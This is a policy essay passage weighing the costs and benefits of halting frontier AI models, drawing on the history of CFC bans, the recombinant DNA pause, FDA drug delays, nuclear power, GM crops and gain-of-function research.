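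A handful of American companies build the strongest AI models, about as many as made CFCs in 1978. But Chinese developers are only months behind, and anyone can download many of their models, so halting the leading companies would hold back the technology only until Chinese developers caught up.

Governments have almost no leverage as funders of frontier AI models, because private investors pay for them. Federal policy on pathogens has the same limit. In July 2026 the White House banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research but left privately funded work for later study. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy sets up a group to monitor biology research that uses AI but does not ban funding for it. An investor could use its money as leverage over an AI company, but Amazon, an investor in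 Anthropic, took its worries about Fable 5 to the government.

Most customers can switch to another AI model if one is halted. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, they could use an older Claude model or a rival's. This makes a halt less disruptive, but the rival's model may be just as unverified, whereas a pump spray used in place of a CFC aerosol contains no CFCs. An older model with a long record of use is a better substitute, although that record provides little evidence about rare faults.

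AI researchers are divided over whether to stop development. In 1974 the scientists who asked for a pause in recombinant DNA research were doing that research themselves, and every laboratory joined the pause. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic did not. Yann LeCun and other prominent researchers reject the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival.

### What delay has cost

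The strongest evidence against precaution comes from medicine, where delaying a useful drug can kill people just as approving a dangerous one can. In the *Cato Journal* in 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that FDA delays had caused 21,000 to 120,000 American deaths per decade. He estimated that the FDA's extra caution, compared with other countries, saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives per decade. By those estimates, the caution caused at least twice as many deaths as it prevented. The range for deaths from delay is wide because nobody can directly observe how many patients a missing drug would have saved.

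A 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues suggests that much of this harm came from slow reviews and not from the burden of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug makers fees and hire more reviewers. Drug makers still had to show that their products were safe and effective, but decisions came sooner. Philipson's team estimated that the faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. An AI regulator with enough staff could likewise demand evidence without causing as much delay.

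For nuclear power, the cost of a delay depends on what generates the electricity in the meantime. A 1-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 7.9 terawatt-hours a year.

Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while gas killed about 3 and nuclear fewer than 0.1. Delaying a large reactor by a year would therefore cause about 200 more deaths if coal filled the gap and about 20 if gas did. Modern filters make coal less deadly than these figures suggest, and regulators did not cause every delay. Many American utilities cancelled reactors because demand grew slowly and borrowing was expensive.

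The direct cost of Europe's halt on GM crops was smaller. American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The effect of Europe still not growing these crops may matter more. Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that planting GM varieties widely in the EU would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5% of European farming's emissions. Most of the cut would come from higher yields, which would reduce the need to clear land elsewhere.

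Halting an AI model would also delay its benefits, such as finding a hospital's security flaws before criminals do. But estimates from drugs transfer poorly to the worst AI risks. The FDA judges many drugs, and an error with one of them harms a limited number of people, so it makes sense to compare average gains and losses. If a model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a hundred good approvals could not make up for one wrong one. A sceptic can answer that this reasoning would justify halting almost anything for which somebody can imagine a catastrophe, so the evidence for the catastrophe still matters.

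### Why halts outlast their plans

The U.S. Government (2014) expected its pause on gain-of-function research to last less than a year. It lasted more than three.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy on high-risk life science research within 120 days, but the White House took almost 15 months. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that even then, projects NIH had flagged in 2025 stayed suspended until agencies wrote their own guidance, which was due in late November 2026. Huxiu's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that there were 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics find the tuberculosis suspensions hard to justify because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

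The EU resumed GM approvals in 2004, but Lieberman and Zito found in *Contested Frames* that GM foods were still scarce in European shops years after the WTO ruling. Consumers had lost confidence in them, and the ruling could not require people to buy them.

The recombinant DNA pause is the exception. Its organisers had tied it to a conference, and the people who had stopped work would also decide how to restart it. In the other cases, officials gained little from ending the halt. They would be blamed if a virus escaped, but few people would notice if the halt prevented a discovery. A pause on a frontier model would be less likely to drag on in this way if the order set an expiry date, named the test that the model had to pass, and required officials to publish their reasons for any extension.

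### The successes that people remember

Defenders of precaution often cite thalidomide and CFCs, and critics reply that these defenders pick the cases that turned out well. People remember Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide, because other countries sold the drug and thousands of children there had severe birth defects. Few can name a reviewer who delayed a useful heart drug, although that delay may have led to more deaths.

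Selection can also make a necessary halt look needless, because a halt that succeeds everywhere prevents the harm that would have justified it. If every country had refused thalidomide, no one would have seen the birth defects, and Kelsey might now be cited as an example of needless bureaucracy. The famous rescues and the apparent wastes of time are therefore not a fair sample, and it is better to judge a decision by whether it was reasonable given what officials knew at the time. Kelsey's refusal was reasonable because Merrell's studies were poor, regardless of what happened later in Germany.

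Recombinant DNA never caused the epidemic that people had feared, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by altered bacteria. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, Paul Berg was asked in 1977 whether he would call for the pause again. He said that it had been right at the time, but that he did not know whether he would make the same choice again.

The precautions might have prevented an epidemic, so its absence does not by itself prove that the fear was mistaken. Scientists learned more by testing the danger directly. In 1979 researchers at NIH reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not infect mice that swallowed them. NIH relaxed most of its restrictions over the following years, and no epidemic followed. Biologists could run this test because they had a specific danger to study and a sealed laboratory to study it in. AI developers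 can run similar tests for some misuse capabilities, but not yet for alignment.
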